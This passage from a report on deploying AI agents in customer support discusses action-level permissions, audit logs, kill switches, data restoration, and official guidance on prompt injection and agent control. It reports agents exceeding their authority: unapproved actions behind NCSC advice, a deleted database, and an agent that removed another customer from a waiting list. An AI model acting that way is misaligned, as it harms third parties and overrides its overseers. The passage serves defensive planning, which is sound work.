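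For the support agent, a switch for each action is much more useful than one for the whole connector, because it would let the administrator leave reading on, turn deletion off and require approval for edits.

A setting in one product doesn't restrict agents in other products. If the administrator turns off refunds in ChatGPT, a vendor's agent with its own connection to the payment system can still issue them. The retailer therefore needs a list of every agent and what each can access, and it should set the most important limits in the payment system, where they apply to every agent.

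Administrators also have to test combinations. OpenAI recommends reviewing each capability alone and alongside the others, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With *n* actions there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, so the original support agent's five tools make 10, while 40 actions from several connectors make 780. No administrator will review 780 pairs by hand. It would be more practical to mark each action with the Rule of Two property it gives an agent, and then look for agents that have all three.

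### Logs that connect a call to a person and a source

OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the task, which agent ran it, the tool and destination, any approval, the result of each policy check, and what changed. With that record, the retailer could see which worker's request led to the refund for the espresso machine and that nobody separately approved the refund.

Finding which text caused a call is harder, because the call doesn't record the sentence that prompted it. The six agencies recommend logging what information each tool retrieved. That log leaves an investigator only two places to look if the agent read one ticket and one customer record before the refund, but it narrows the search much less if the agent read 200 emails. If the vendor also logged the origin labels that systems like CaMeL and FIDES attach to values, the investigator could trace the call more precisely.

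Advice differs on how much text to log. David C suggests that companies may need the model's full input and output, along with tool use. OpenAI advises companies to minimize or redact sensitive content and keep references to it, since a complete log would become a store of private data. A log that copies every ticket gives a thief another place to steal from, but a reference is useless if someone has since edited or deleted the ticket.

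The retailer could resolve this by having the ticket system keep every version of a ticket for a fixed period and the agent's log record the version number. Investigators could then retrieve the exact text without a second copy of the whole database. This requires the agent vendor and the platform to use matching identifiers, which the retailer should check before buying.

David C also recommends watching for failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose an agent that handles kettle complaints tries to open the table of staff accounts and the database blocks it. No harm is done, but someone should read the ticket that preceded the attempt. A company that logs only successful actions would miss the attempt.

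Logs also need protection from the agent. The agencies recommend that agents have no permission to change them, and that a person approve any request to delete them. In the Drift thefts, the intruder deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect the underlying logs, which customers could still examine. A company also needs staff to read the logs. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes the important entries hard to find.

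### Stopping an agent and restoring data

If a vendor runs the agent, the retailer may not be able to both stop it and cancel all its credentials directly. The retailer could block the agent from the ticket system within minutes while copies of its email or payment tokens remained valid elsewhere. OpenAI recommends practicing how to stop an agent and cancel its credentials before giving it much freedom, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

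The NCSC published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organizations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connections to both the model and the network. Without the model, an agent can't choose another action, though a call it has already sent may still complete.

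Stopping the agent doesn't repair its changes. To undo a session, the retailer's staff would have to:

1. List every record that the session changed, with the old and new values.
2. Restore the old value wherever the agent's value is still in place.
3. Have a worker decide each case in which someone has changed the value since.
4. Find the people and programs that used the false value in the meantime, and check what they did with it.

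The first three steps require the platform to keep a history that identifies the agent's session. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity, since a history that shows only the worker's name would mix the worker's correct edits with the agent's. The fourth step is the slowest. If the false value was a delivery date, for example, staff may have to review every refund decision that depended on it.

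A customer may be unable to restore data from a backup itself, as with PocketOS, which depended on its hosting company to recover the deleted database. Sometimes an agent's action affects something outside the customer's systems. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it, so only whoever ran the list could put the other customer back.

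### What the official guidance recommends

The joint guidance from the six agencies restricts agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and rules out broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Strictly applied, these limits would exclude the retailer's agent, which reads customers' names, addresses and orders. Yet the same guidance covers how to approve high-stakes actions, including the deletion of critical records. It doesn't explain how to distinguish a low-risk task from one that becomes acceptable with enough controls.

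OpenAI would let companies expand an agent's authority as they gain evidence that its limits work. The agencies also support gradual expansion, but they put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. The retailer could follow both by starting with drafts and proposed refunds, then adding small automatic refunds once it has tested its payment limits with hostile tickets. Customer data would still be sensitive at every stage.

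The agencies and David C also differ in how much they rely on models. The joint guidance includes ordinary access controls but also recommends filters for prompt injection, agents that check each other's work, and approval by several agents for actions of moderate risk. David C puts more weight on safeguards that don't use a language model. He is wary of filters that block known phrases and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong use for a language model. His position is safer for refunds, because one well-written ticket could mislead several agents, particularly if they use the same model.

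The NCSC co-wrote the joint guidance, so this is partly a difference of emphasis within one organization. In its interim advice in August, the NCSC moved closer to David C's view. It warned against relying only on protections built into a model or agent framework, and recommended blocking network connections by default. The NCSC says formal guidance will replace the interim advice.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, wrote *Prompt Injections* (2026) for state and local governments. Its recommendations begin with an acceptable-use policy. According to Help Net Security's summary, they also include training staff to recognize malicious prompts, recording which systems AI tools can reach, applying least privilege, and requiring human approval for actions that involve sensitive data or run code. The training is the weakest of these, because a worker may never see hidden text,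 and a false claim in a complaint may look ordinary. The approval rule is too broad for a support desk, where nearly every action involves personal data. In April 2026, CIS and two security companies released more specific guides to language models, agents and MCP, according to Security MEA's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides*.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate lists for language model applications and for agents. More than 100 contributors worked on the agent list, the GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. A company can use the lists to check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack, but it can't tell from a general ranking which risk is greatest for a particular support desk. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for planning, but note that its 2025 list for language models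 may miss attacks specific to agents.

OWASP has since moved toward advice on how tightly to control agents. In June 2026 it introduced a maturity framework, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes as a decision tool for matching a company's oversight to the agents it uses. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an updated list for language models and a new standard for controlling agents.

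The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has contributed mostly general principles. OpenAI and the six agencies refer to its work on zero trust, which means verifying each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Zero trust supports checking permissions at every tool call, but it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. For agents specifically, OpenAI cites a NIST standards initiative and an analysis of responses to a request for information, which are steps toward a standard that companies could apply.

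The joint guidance's design advice is mainly for developers, but its advice on deploying and operating agents is for both vendors and customers. Both are therefore supposed to monitor the agent, limit its privileges and prepare for incidents, with no rule for dividing the work. The retailer has to settle in its contract who stores the tokens, how soon the vendor must report a breach, which logs the retailer can export, and who can shut the agent down at any hour.
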